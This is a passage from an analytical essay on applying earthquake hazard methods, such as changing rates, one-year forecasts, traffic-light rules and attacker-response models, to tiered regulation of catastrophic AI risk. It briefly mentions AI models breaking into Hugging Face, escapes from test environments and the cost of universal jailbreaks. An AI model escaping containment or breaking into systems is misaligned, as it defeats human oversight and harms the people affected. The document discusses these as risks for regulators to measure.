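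Today's AI incident records are not complete enough for this. Seismologists know roughly above what magnitude their instruments catch every earthquake, and they fit the line only to those earthquakes. AI incident databases have no such level. Murray and colleagues found that attackers rarely reveal failed attempts and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues note that the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part. Anterola and colleagues contrast the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of $500 billion in losses worldwide. The two figures differ in coverage, but underreporting probably explains much of the gap. A new reporting law could also double the number of known incidents in a year when the true number fell.

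### From a test score to success in the real world

Seismologists fit their ground-motion models to recordings of earthquakes for which they know both the magnitude and the shaking. To do the same for AI, researchers would need cases in which they know both a model's test score and how much the model helped someone do something dangerous. Few such cases exist, and one of the best had a result quite different from what most people expected.

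In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks related to making a virus, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. Half had only the internet, and the others also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. According to Parry and colleagues, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI. The median forecast for the AI group, made before the results came out, was 27%.

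Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with little training in biology performed at or above expert level with help from AI. Knowing what to do is a separate skill from getting cells to grow, and a written test mostly measures knowledge. An event tree that used a written test score as the chance of success in a laboratory would have been wrong by a wide margin in mid-2025.

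The trial was so small that its percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, and it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from summer 2025. Forecasters expected newer models to help more, but to raise the success rate only to 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may also be too low, since the institute's earlier panel badly underestimated AI's progress on the virology test.

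When the 65 people who answered a second survey learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The laboratory forecast had been off by a factor of five, but the result did not affect most of the other steps in their reasoning. When asked to imagine that half of the novices succeeded instead of 5%, they gave 1.3%, so a tenfold increase at one stage raised the total about fourfold.

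Researchers could run similar trials for other stages. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results with a risk model's predictions before using them as inputs to the model. A dozen trials with different models and tasks would begin to show the average relation between score and success and the scatter around it, as a ground-motion model does for shaking. Until then, estimates of the relation come mainly from experts.

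### Disagreement among experts

Experts' estimates vary widely. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasts for a large outbreak were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times higher. Answers to broader questions can also vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

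Seismic codes use the weighted mean, whereas the studies of epidemics report medians. If one of 46 experts answered 50% and everyone else answered 0.3%, the median would be 0.3% and the mean about 1.4%. A regulator who uses the median ignores an expert who might be right about a disaster, but with the mean, a single eccentric can determine the tier. Seismologists reduce this problem by weighting models that a panel has examined, rather than just weighting people. AI regulators could do the same with written risk models, but they should decide how to combine the estimates before seeing them.

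The way a survey divides up its questions also matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of them, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Catastrophic meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one would be

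1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

They certainly overlap, so the implied total is lower than the sum of the answers. An analyst who added the answers would get a total that many of the experts might reject. Asking the experts for the total as well would expose the inconsistency.

One way to narrow the range is to score experts on questions that will soon have answers. For the AI group in the laboratory trial, the superforecasters' median forecast was 16%, while the virologists, who knew the work best, forecast 40%. The 15 people with the most accurate forecasts about the trial had a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, so weighting by accuracy would have changed the estimate only modestly. It's also unclear whether skill at predicting a laboratory trial carries over to predicting terrorism. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, the participants agreed much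 more closely, which could reflect learning, conformity or both.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether to believe them. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One of the nine experts also gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

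Simulated experts cost less than human ones and agree more, but the agreement is partly spurious. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) lists reduced variation and homogenised opinions among the faults of language models that stand in for security professionals. When researchers asked AI models the question about existential risk, the answers varied only a fifth as much as the human ones and clustered near 10%. Models learn from much the same text, so their answers are far from independent. An AI regulator could widen the range of those answers by hand, as USGS did with its western ground-motion models, and take the width from human experts. Jackson and colleagues also object that the system estimating the danger may be of the same kind as the system being assessed, and may have reasons to bias its answer.

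### Harms that nobody listed

Earthquakes sometimes occur on unmapped faults. Seismologists account for this by adding a background rate, based on where past earthquakes have occurred, to the rates for known faults. An event tree for AI leaves out unidentified paths to harm unless the analyst adds a similar allowance.

All nine of SaferAI's scenarios begin with a human attacker, so none covers what happened seven months after the study came out, when OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. SaferAI chose scenarios partly by how common they had been and partly by how much AI was likely to help. These criteria are reasonable for a first model of cybercrime, but they favour familiar attacks.

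Wisakanto and colleagues try to make the list more complete. Their assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect, and ask what could go wrong with each. They also work backwards from possible harms to the abilities that would make them possible. This should catch more than brainstorming, but it produces a very long list. The method still depends on somebody thinking of the harm, and the researchers warn that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never anticipated.

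A background rate for AI could come from incident reports. If 25% of the incidents in a year fit none of the modelled scenarios, the analyst could multiply the total rate for the modelled scenarios by 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33. This assumes that the scenarios cover severe incidents as well as they cover minor ones. That is plausible for fraud and ransomware, where investigators have seen thousands of cases of all sizes. It is much less plausible for loss of control, where there have been a few minor incidents and no severe ones. The allowance for unmodelled loss-of-control scenarios could easily exceed the total for the modelled ones.

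## Allowing for rates that change

Even a good estimate of how often AI causes catastrophes would soon go out of date. Seismologists can turn a yearly rate into a 50-year probability because the forces behind natural earthquakes hardly change in that time. AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few months, and criminals and defenders both learn to use them. Statisticians call a process non-stationary if its rate or pattern changes over time. A 50-year probability for such a process makes sense only if someone can model the change.

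### Probability under a changing rate

The formula P = 1 − exp(−λt) multiplies a constant rate by the length of the period. If the rate changes, the area under its graph takes the place of that product:

P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

Here λ(s) is the yearly rate at time s, and events must still arrive independently of one another.

Suppose catastrophes start at a rate of 0.001 a year and the rate doubles every year, so that λ(s) = 0.001 × 2ˢ. Over five years, the area under λ(s) is 0.001 × (2⁵ − 1) / ln 2 = 0.0447, which gives a probability of about 4.4%, compared with 0.5% at a constant rate. Over ten years, the probability is 77%, compared with 1% at a constant rate. The return period at the start is 1,000 years, but there is an even chance of a catastrophe within nine years.

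Extending the example to 50 years gives a final rate of more than a trillion catastrophes a year, which is absurd, so the doubling has to stop before then. The 50-year probability depends almost entirely on when it stops.

### How long a tier boundary stays valid

A regulator might put a type of model in a lower tier because its catastrophe rate, r, is below a limit, L. If the rate doubles every d years, it will be r × 2^(t/d) after t years. Setting that equal to L and solving for t gives the time until the rate reaches the limit:

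t = d × log₂(L / r)

A tenfold margin is used up after the rate doubles log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 times. This takes 3.3 years if the rate doubles yearly, and about one year if it doubles every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time of the rate | Limit is twice the current rate | Limit is 10 times the current rate | Limit is 100 times the current rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
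| 1 year | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 17 years | 33 years |

An error in the estimated current rate also changes when the boundary expires. If the true rate is twice the estimate, the boundary expires one doubling time early. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for a large outbreak covered a 200-fold range, or 7.6 doublings. If the rate doubles every year, experts at the two ends of that range would disagree by more than seven years about when it reaches the limit.

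When the rate is rising, a limit on the chance of catastrophe over the next 12 months is stricter than a limit on today's rate. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the average rate over the coming year is almost four times the current one. If the current rate is a tenth of the limit, the 12-month average will reach the limit in about five months.

### METR's doubling time

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR runs models on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

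From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and METR (2026) found the same rate after enlarging its set of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Nobody knows how the length of tasks a model can complete relates to risk. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledged that it was unclear how rising capability corresponds to real-world impact. If the catastrophe rate grew in proportion to the time horizon, it would double every 3.6 months. If it grew with the square root of the horizon, it would double every 7.2 months, and if it grew with the square, every 1.8 months. The rate could also stay flat until models can complete the hardest step of an attack, and then jump.

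The doubling time is fairly robust to errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. When ErnestScribbler (2026) varied those estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

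Naam (2026) makes a sharper criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. An extrapolation of METR's results gives the best AI of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

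Attacks are probably closer to messy office work than to METR's tidy tasks, so Naam's data are a good reason not to use 3.6 months as the doubling time of risk. But an 80% success rate is a strict test for an attacker, since a criminal who can try a hundred times may need only one success.

### Five sources of change

METR's trend follows the best model available at each date. An individual model does not improve with the trend, but its risk can still change after release. A regulator therefore needs to distinguish between the reasons a rate changes.

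| Source of change | Effect on the rate | What a regulator could track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New models | They make possible attacks that earlier models could not support | Capability tests before release |
| Cheaper training | More developers can build a model of a given ability | The compute needed to reach a fixed test score |
| Wider access | More people could misuse a given model | Users, downloads and prices |
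| Better tools around a released model | Attempts succeed more often, although the model is the same | Repeat tests of old models with new tools |
| Improving defences | Attempts succeed less often | Time taken to repair flaws, and the share of attacks that defenders stop |

In the simple formula λ = n × p, access mostly affects the number of attempts, n, while tools and defences mostly affect the chance of success, p. These effects multiply, so the doublings per year add. If wider access doubles n every year, better tools double p every two years, and improving defences halve p every year, the net change is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 doublings a year, so the catastrophe rate, λ, doubles every two years. If defences instead halved p every six months, the rate would halve every two years, and a boundary that is strict enough today would remain so.

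AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, so the rate of cyberattacks may not rise as AI becomes more capable. Defences against an engineered virus, such as vaccines and screening of DNA orders, depend much more on factories and laws, which usually change slowly.

These effects also occur on different timescales. A new tool can suddenly make every copy of a released model more dangerous, whereas a new model adds an entry to the map without changing the older ones. A single expiry date for the whole map would be too late for some entries and needlessly early for others.

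### One-year maps for earthquakes caused by industry

Between 1980 and 2000, Oklahoma had about two earthquakes a year of magnitude 2.7 or more. In 2015 it had about 4,000. Oil and gas companies were disposing of wastewater by pumping it deep underground, where it changes the pressure on faults and can bring them closer to slipping.

Petersen, Moschetti and colleagues (2017) explain in *2017 One-Year Seismic-Hazard Forecast for the Central and Eastern United States* that USGS leaves such earthquakes out of the building-code maps because their rates change faster than committees can approve a code. A building designed for the earthquakes of 2015 might stand for decades after the pumping stopped.

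The agency issued separate one-year forecasts for 2016, 2017 and 2018 instead. Its seismologists counted earthquakes over several recent periods, relied mostly on the previous year's counts, and did the usual hazard calculation. They assumed rates would stay roughly the same for a year. USGS's *2016 one-year seismic hazard forecast for the Central and Eastern United States* gave north-central Oklahoma and southern Kansas a 5% to 12% chance of damaging shaking during the year, similar to parts of California. Near some active areas, the hazard was more than three times as high as in the 2014 long-term model.

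With so many earthquakes, the team could check the forecast within a year. All 21 of Oklahoma's earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in 2016 fell inside the zone of highest hazard, including one of magnitude 5.8, the largest ever recorded in the state. If each place in a zone has a 5% to 12% chance of damaging shaking, roughly that share of the zone should experience it. In what they call an informal check, Petersen and colleagues estimated the share at 5.5% (with a range of 2.8% to 17%) from the larger earthquakes alone, and at 9.1% when they included those down to magnitude 4. The forecast did worse in north Texas and north Arkansas, which had no earthquakes of magnitude 2.7 or more that year.

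The 2017 map performed well, but less well than its predecessor. Brooks, Neely and colleagues (2019), in *Assessments of the Performance of the 2017 One-Year Seismic Hazard Forecast*, compared it with the public's reports of shaking. When they simulated many possible years under the map's own assumptions, chance alone rarely produced such a decline in performance. They concluded that companies had probably reduced their pumping, possibly because of regulation and economic pressure. The map was more accurate about where earthquakes would occur. *2018 one-year seismic hazard forecast for the central and eastern United States* (Petersen, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost all of the 2017 earthquakes in the three most active areas occurred where that year's map showed the highest hazard.

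An AI regulator could produce a one-year map for ransomware in much the same way, using the past year's attempts and successes for each type of model and deployment. The forecast would probably influence the outcome, because developers may respond to a high estimate by adding safeguards. The estimate would then look too high a year later, even if it was right when published. The regulator could avoid this by forecasting rates for a stated level of use and safeguards, as a seismologist might forecast earthquakes for a stated volume of injected wastewater.

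Estimating a rate also requires deciding which events to count. Seismologists usually remove aftershocks, because the Poisson formula assumes independent events. In the Oklahoma–Kansas area, this reduced the 2016 count from about 2,500 earthquakes to 162. Llenos and Michael (2017), in *Space-time earthquake rate models for one-year hazard forecasts in Oklahoma*, warn that some of the removed earthquakes could still do damage. AI incidents also come in clusters. If somebody publishes a way round a model's safeguards and 300 criminals use it, a regulator should count one event when estimating how often new weaknesses appear, but 300 when estimating damage.

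### Traffic-light rules

Some regulators also tie restrictions directly to earthquakes as they happen. Under a "traffic light" rule, an operator works normally while the light is green, takes precautions at amber and stops at red. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's oil and gas wells, adopted such rules for fracking, the practice of cracking rock with high-pressure fluid. Under its 2018 version, operators had to respond to an earthquake of magnitude 2.0, pause for at least six hours at 2.5 and suspend work at 3.5. The commission has also ordered companies to cut wastewater volumes or close wastewater wells, including 37 wells after the magnitude 5.8 earthquake.

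A traffic-light system doesn't need a forecast of the rate, which is an advantage when rates change quickly. But it depends on small events coming before large ones, and on the danger ending when the operator stops. In 2006, engineers at a geothermal project in Basel, Switzerland, stopped pumping water after a magnitude 2.6 earthquake exceeded their limit, and one of magnitude 3.4 followed hours later. In Pohang, South Korea, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck in 2017, about two months after engineers had last pumped water into a geothermal well.

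We can use the Gutenberg–Richter relation to estimate how often the warning comes too late. If b is 1, one in ten earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more is at least 3.5. So there is a 10% chance that the first earthquake large enough to require a pause also requires suspension.

For AI, the lights could respond to escapes from test environments, successful attacks on safeguards or losses from AI-assisted crime. If losses follow a power law, one in 100 incidents above $10 million will exceed $1 billion when α is 1, and one in 25 when α is 0.7. A trigger based on failed or harmless escapes would give more warning than one based on losses, but developers would have to report those escapes.

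A red light also works only if someone can switch the model off. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and California's November proposals would let the state order that in an emergency. Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can't withdraw them, so the regulator would have to decide before release, based on an estimate of the risk.

### Faults that build up strain

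Natural earthquakes do not occur at a perfectly constant rate either. Strain accumulates on a fault and a large earthquake releases much of it, so another large one soon afterwards is less likely. Time-dependent models account for this by using the time since the last rupture.

If the intervals between a fault's large earthquakes follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 200 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of another in the next 50 years is about 8% when the last one was 50 years ago and 34% when it was 200 years ago. A constant-rate model with the same average interval gives 20% in both cases. Building codes use national maps based on the constant-rate model.

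Parkfield, California, on the San Andreas Fault, was an unusually good place to test earthquake forecasting. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had occurred there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years. In 1985 researchers forecast the next one for around 1988 and were 95% confident that it would come before 1993. It came in 2004. They were right about the place and roughly right about the size, but their range of dates was much too narrow, even though they had six earlier earthquakes and a plausible physical mechanism to work from.

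AI catastrophes have no known cycle, so elapsed time does not help predict them the way it can help predict earthquakes. The useful part of the method is that it ties the rate to a measured condition. For a deployed model, that condition could be the number of months since someone last tested its safeguards against new attacks. Before using that number, a regulator would need evidence of how quickly safeguards weaken.

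### The dispute over flood maps

Because of climate change, hydrologists have argued about changing rates for longer than AI researchers have. American flood maps commonly mark the area with a 1% chance of flooding each year, which amounts to a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage. If the yearly chance doubled, the 30-year chance would be 45%. Engineers traditionally estimate these chances from past river flows, assuming that the probabilities stay the same.

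Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity is dead* that climate change had made this assumption untenable. They wrote that governments and companies were spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure and still planning it on that assumption.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that a changing-rate model needs reliable information about the change. If engineers know how quickly a city has spread across a river basin, they can include that in the model. But every extra parameter makes the estimate less precise, and if the projected change is wrong, the estimate is also more biased than one from a constant rate. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, also called the announcement premature.

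In *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) accepted that climate projections are uncertain and that a changing-rate model still needs a stable random part. They asked whether planners should ignore a change just because it is hard to quantify. A real trend can go undetected for years in noisy data, so failing to find one is weak evidence that nothing has changed. They also noted that some critics wanted to allow for more uncertainty in the future than in the past, which is itself a change in the probability distribution. They did not claim to have a replacement for the old method.

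Both sides' arguments apply when there are few AI incidents to count. Suppose a regulator counts 15 serious incidents in one year and 25 in the next. The best estimate is that incidents are growing by two-thirds a year, but the 95% range runs from a 12% fall to slightly more than a threefold rise. A standard test would therefore not rule out a constant rate, which is Milly and colleagues' worry. If the regulator projects that range three years ahead, it runs from a fall of a third to a 32-fold rise, which supports Montanari and Koutsoyiannis.

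The critics' point about long projections and Milly and colleagues' warning against assuming no change both hold for AI. USGS found a sensible compromise in Oklahoma by assuming a constant earthquake rate for only one year and then counting again. An AI regulator could do the same, with a wider margin to allow for changes during the year.

### Boundaries that follow a trend

A regulator could also let a boundary move between revisions of the map. If developers need half as much compute each year to reach the same ability, a boundary that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP should fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. A boundary that moved this way might have covered more of the Claude models that McCandlish described. It would also cover smaller developers sooner, as Sacks fears.

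Putting the trend into law in advance is risky because the trend can change. A schedule based on a seven-month doubling time would allow for about 3.3-fold growth in a year. If the doubling time were 3.6 months instead, growth would be tenfold, and the schedule would be wrong by a factor of three after 12 months.

Experts revise such forecasts quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to her original forecast, but they used new and harder tasks, so the result doesn't show which of her two judgements was better.

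Indexing the boundary to measured results avoids forecasting but introduces measurement error. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that range covers about a year of progress. Tests also need replacing when they become too easy. The regulator should then run the old and new tests on the same models, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index. Otherwise, switching tests could make the boundary jump.

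### Whether fast change defeats the method

If rates change quickly, a hazard map could be out of date by the time it takes effect. USGS published its latest hazard model in 2023, and the building code is expected to adopt it in 2030. A rate that doubled every year would rise 128-fold in that time. Even a much faster AI regulator might need six months to collect expert estimates and another six to consult on them. If the rate doubled every 3.6 months, it would rise about tenfold during that year, so a boundary set with a tenfold margin would have no margin left when it took effect.

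The pace may also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check these findings.

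Gradual acceleration makes little difference to a short-lived map. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a tenfold margin lasts about ten and a half months instead of 12. A sudden jump is much worse. If a new model makes a previously impossible attack possible, last year's rate for that attack was zero, so no doubling time can describe the increase.

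Supporters can reply that a map only has to last until the next one. The Oklahoma forecasts applied the ordinary seismic method to a shorter timescale and were useful even when pumping changed during the year. Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date, and without an estimated rate nobody can calculate when. A regulator could update the map faster by keeping the risk model and replacing only the inputs that have changed, such as test scores, user numbers and incident counts.

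That reply is convincing where incidents are frequent enough to show a changing rate within a year, as ransomware attacks probably are. The Oklahoma forecasts depended on the thousands of small earthquakes the state had each year. Engineered epidemics and serious losses of control have no such record, so a yearly map of those risks would mostly follow changes in test results and expert opinion. Regulators could still use it to spot a sharp rise in estimated danger, but after a year without such an event they would know little more about whether the estimates had been right.

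## Allowing for adversaries who respond

A fault produces the same earthquakes whether or not anyone publishes a hazard map. But criminals could use a map of AI risk to find weak places and attack them, and AI companies could design their models to fall just inside a lower tier. Either response would change the rates that the map estimates, so a regulator also has to predict how people will react to the map.

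### The threat formula and displaced attacks

Security analysts often estimate the risk of an attack with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts the attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss. This estimate is wrong when an analyst changes the vulnerability but not the threat, because attackers choose targets partly for their vulnerability.

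Suppose an attacker who wants to do the most damage will make one attempt to misuse an AI model and can choose between two routes. Route A has a 0.4 chance of success and would cause a loss of $10 million. Route B has a 0.3 chance and would cause a loss of $8 million. The expected losses are $4 million and $2.4 million, so the attacker picks A. If the developer adds a safeguard that halves A's chance of success, the attacker switches to B, and the expected loss falls to $2.4 million. An analyst who assumes the attacker will still pick A calculates an expected loss of $2 million and wrongly concludes that the safeguard has halved the risk. Further work on A would not reduce the expected loss unless the developer also reduced the risk from B.

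A safeguard can even increase the risk. If route B would cause a loss of 20 instead of 8, an attacker who cared only about succeeding would still start with A and switch to B once the safeguard was in place. The safeguard would raise the expected loss from 4 to 6.

Not every attacker switches. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. For ordinary crime, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of preventive measures and found displacement in about a quarter of their observations. About equally often, crime fell in neighbouring places the measure did not cover. If half the attackers in the first example switched to B, the expected loss would be 2.2.

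Switching between AI models may be easier than switching from hijacking to kidnapping, although an attacker still has to find out which model is weaker. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that safeguards vary greatly between companies and types of danger, and that testers got round some of them quickly and cheaply. It warns that terrorists who fail with one model could try others. A regulator should therefore track where attackers go after they give up on a model. If 100 attackers a year give up on one model and 60 of them move to a competitor's, the regulator has to subtract 100 attempts from the first model's yearly rate and add 60 to the second's.

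### The dispute over terrorism risk analysis

American risk analysts argued about this problem for years after the Department of Homeland Security produced a bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. The department ranked 28 biological agents using a long event tree, and experts supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions at each stage.

The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, published a review of the assessment in 2008. Its committee accepted random variables for natural disasters but not as the only way to represent terrorists, who watch the defences and adjust. The committee wrote that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also found mathematical errors and criticised the department for reporting only relative risks, which made the results impossible to reproduce. It advised against using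 the assessment for any decision until the department had corrected it. Relative risks would also be unhelpful for AI tiers, because nobody can compare a ranking with a limit on the yearly rate of catastrophes.

One of Cox's objections to the formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) is that it ignores correlations between the three factors. Suppose a system is weak half the time, with a vulnerability of 0.8, and strong the other half, with a vulnerability of 0.2. Attackers strike with probability 0.2 in the weak periods and never in the strong ones. Multiplying the average threat (0.1) by the average vulnerability (0.5) gives a 5% chance of a successful attack. The true chance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%, because attackers strike only when the system is weak.

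Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They called expected loss "a useful first-order indicator" and argued that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or a storm, depends on what the analyst knows. They also thought no single method was likely to be enough in such a new field.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with small counterexamples. In one, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too difficult. He carries out the third. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely never happen, however good the experts are. An attacker who is unsure what will work might instead attempt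 whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would prove correct.

Another of their counterexamples doesn't require the attacker to see the defender's estimates. It uses invented records of two types of attack.

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
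| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as often as type A for both groups. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because skilled attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who has only that row would strengthen the defences against type A, and if this pushes skilled attackers towards type B, their success rate rises from 50% to 91%. An AI developer could make the same mistake with its records of misuse if the most skilled attackers happen to favour one method.

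Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox responded that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, and the examples prove that the formula can put defences in the wrong order. But the examples don't show how often this happens in practice, and Ezell's question about scale is fair.

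Brown and Cox also cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the claim that experts' forecasts of political and military events are slightly less useful than random guesses. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some people did much better than chance, which weakens this part of the argument.

A second review, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), found that the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were near the state of the art and that analysts had checked them against extensive data. It judged none of the terrorism methods adequate for supporting decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested. The committee still thought threat, vulnerability and consequence a reasonable way to organise information, and it recommended looking for alternatives to fixed probabilities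 of attack. For AI too, it seems right to use the formula as a list of things to estimate, provided analysts re-estimate the threat whenever a safeguard changes.

The committee also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk. An AI regulator that wants one limit for both attacks and accidents would have a similar problem, because it would be adding a poorly tested estimate to a better one.

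### Modelling the attacker's choice

Cox recommends models with two levels. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss. If the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, the defender solves

min over d of [ max over a of p(a, d) × L(a) ]

where d is a defence, a is a route of attack, p is the chance that the attack succeeds against that defence and L is the loss.

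In the earlier example, the developer put all its effort into halving A's chance of success, which left an expected loss of 2.4. Suppose it could divide the same 50% reduction between the two routes. The best division takes about 44% off A's chance and 6% off B's. This leaves an expected loss of roughly 2.25 on either route, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The improvement is small, but the developer would never find it by working on whichever route looks worst.

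Such a model also has to include what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox imagine two plans of attack, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan by 90%, or from both by 80%. An attacker who knows only these numbers will choose B, so defending against B looks best. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and turns to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Defending against B alone then saves an average of 540,000 lives, and defending against both saves 576,000. Finding out beforehand is often easy with AI, because an attacker can test a model's safeguards before committing to a plan.

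The weakness of these models is that the analyst must know a lot about attackers' aims, options and information. A gang that wants money and a sect that wants deaths would respond differently to the same safeguard. Brown and Cox suggest listing every set of attack probabilities that fits the evidence and choosing the defence whose worst result across the list is least bad. This avoids false precision, but it produces a choice of defence, not a yearly rate that a regulator could compare with a limit. In an AI tier system, these models would be most useful for deciding which safeguards a tier should require and for checking that a new requirement does not just move attackers to another route.

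### Probabilities given an attempt

A regulator could leave out the threat and limit only the chance that an attempt succeeds. An AI tier could allow a 10% chance that a specified attacker gets past a model's safeguards, just as the seismic code accepts a 10% chance of collapse in the maximum considered shaking.

The regulator would need to specify the attacker quite closely. Brown and Cox point out that the chance of success "given that it occurs" depends on the attacker's patience, since someone who waits for a good moment will succeed more often. Persistence matters too. If each try has a 0.5% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them has a

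1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could truthfully report either figure.

Money may be a workable measure of an attacker's strength. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what it would cost to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safeguards, for each model and type of danger. Where the testers found none, it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. With enough such results, an analyst could draw a fragility curve for safeguards, using the attacker's spending in place of the strength of shaking. The analyst would have to update the curve often, because one published jailbreak can reduce the cost to almost nothing.

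A conditional probability is much easier to test than a yearly rate, because testers can make the attempts themselves. But it could be the same for a model that attracts one serious attacker in ten years and one that attracts fifty a year. So a regulator couldn't add up the figures for several models, or tell whether they met a limit such as one incident in 1,250 years.

### The design basis threat

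According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its rules have included a "design basis threat" since 1979. This is a general description of the adversaries that a nuclear plant must defend against "with high assurance". The current text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and may come through several entrances at once. They have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider. The rule also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but it gives no probability for any of these threats.

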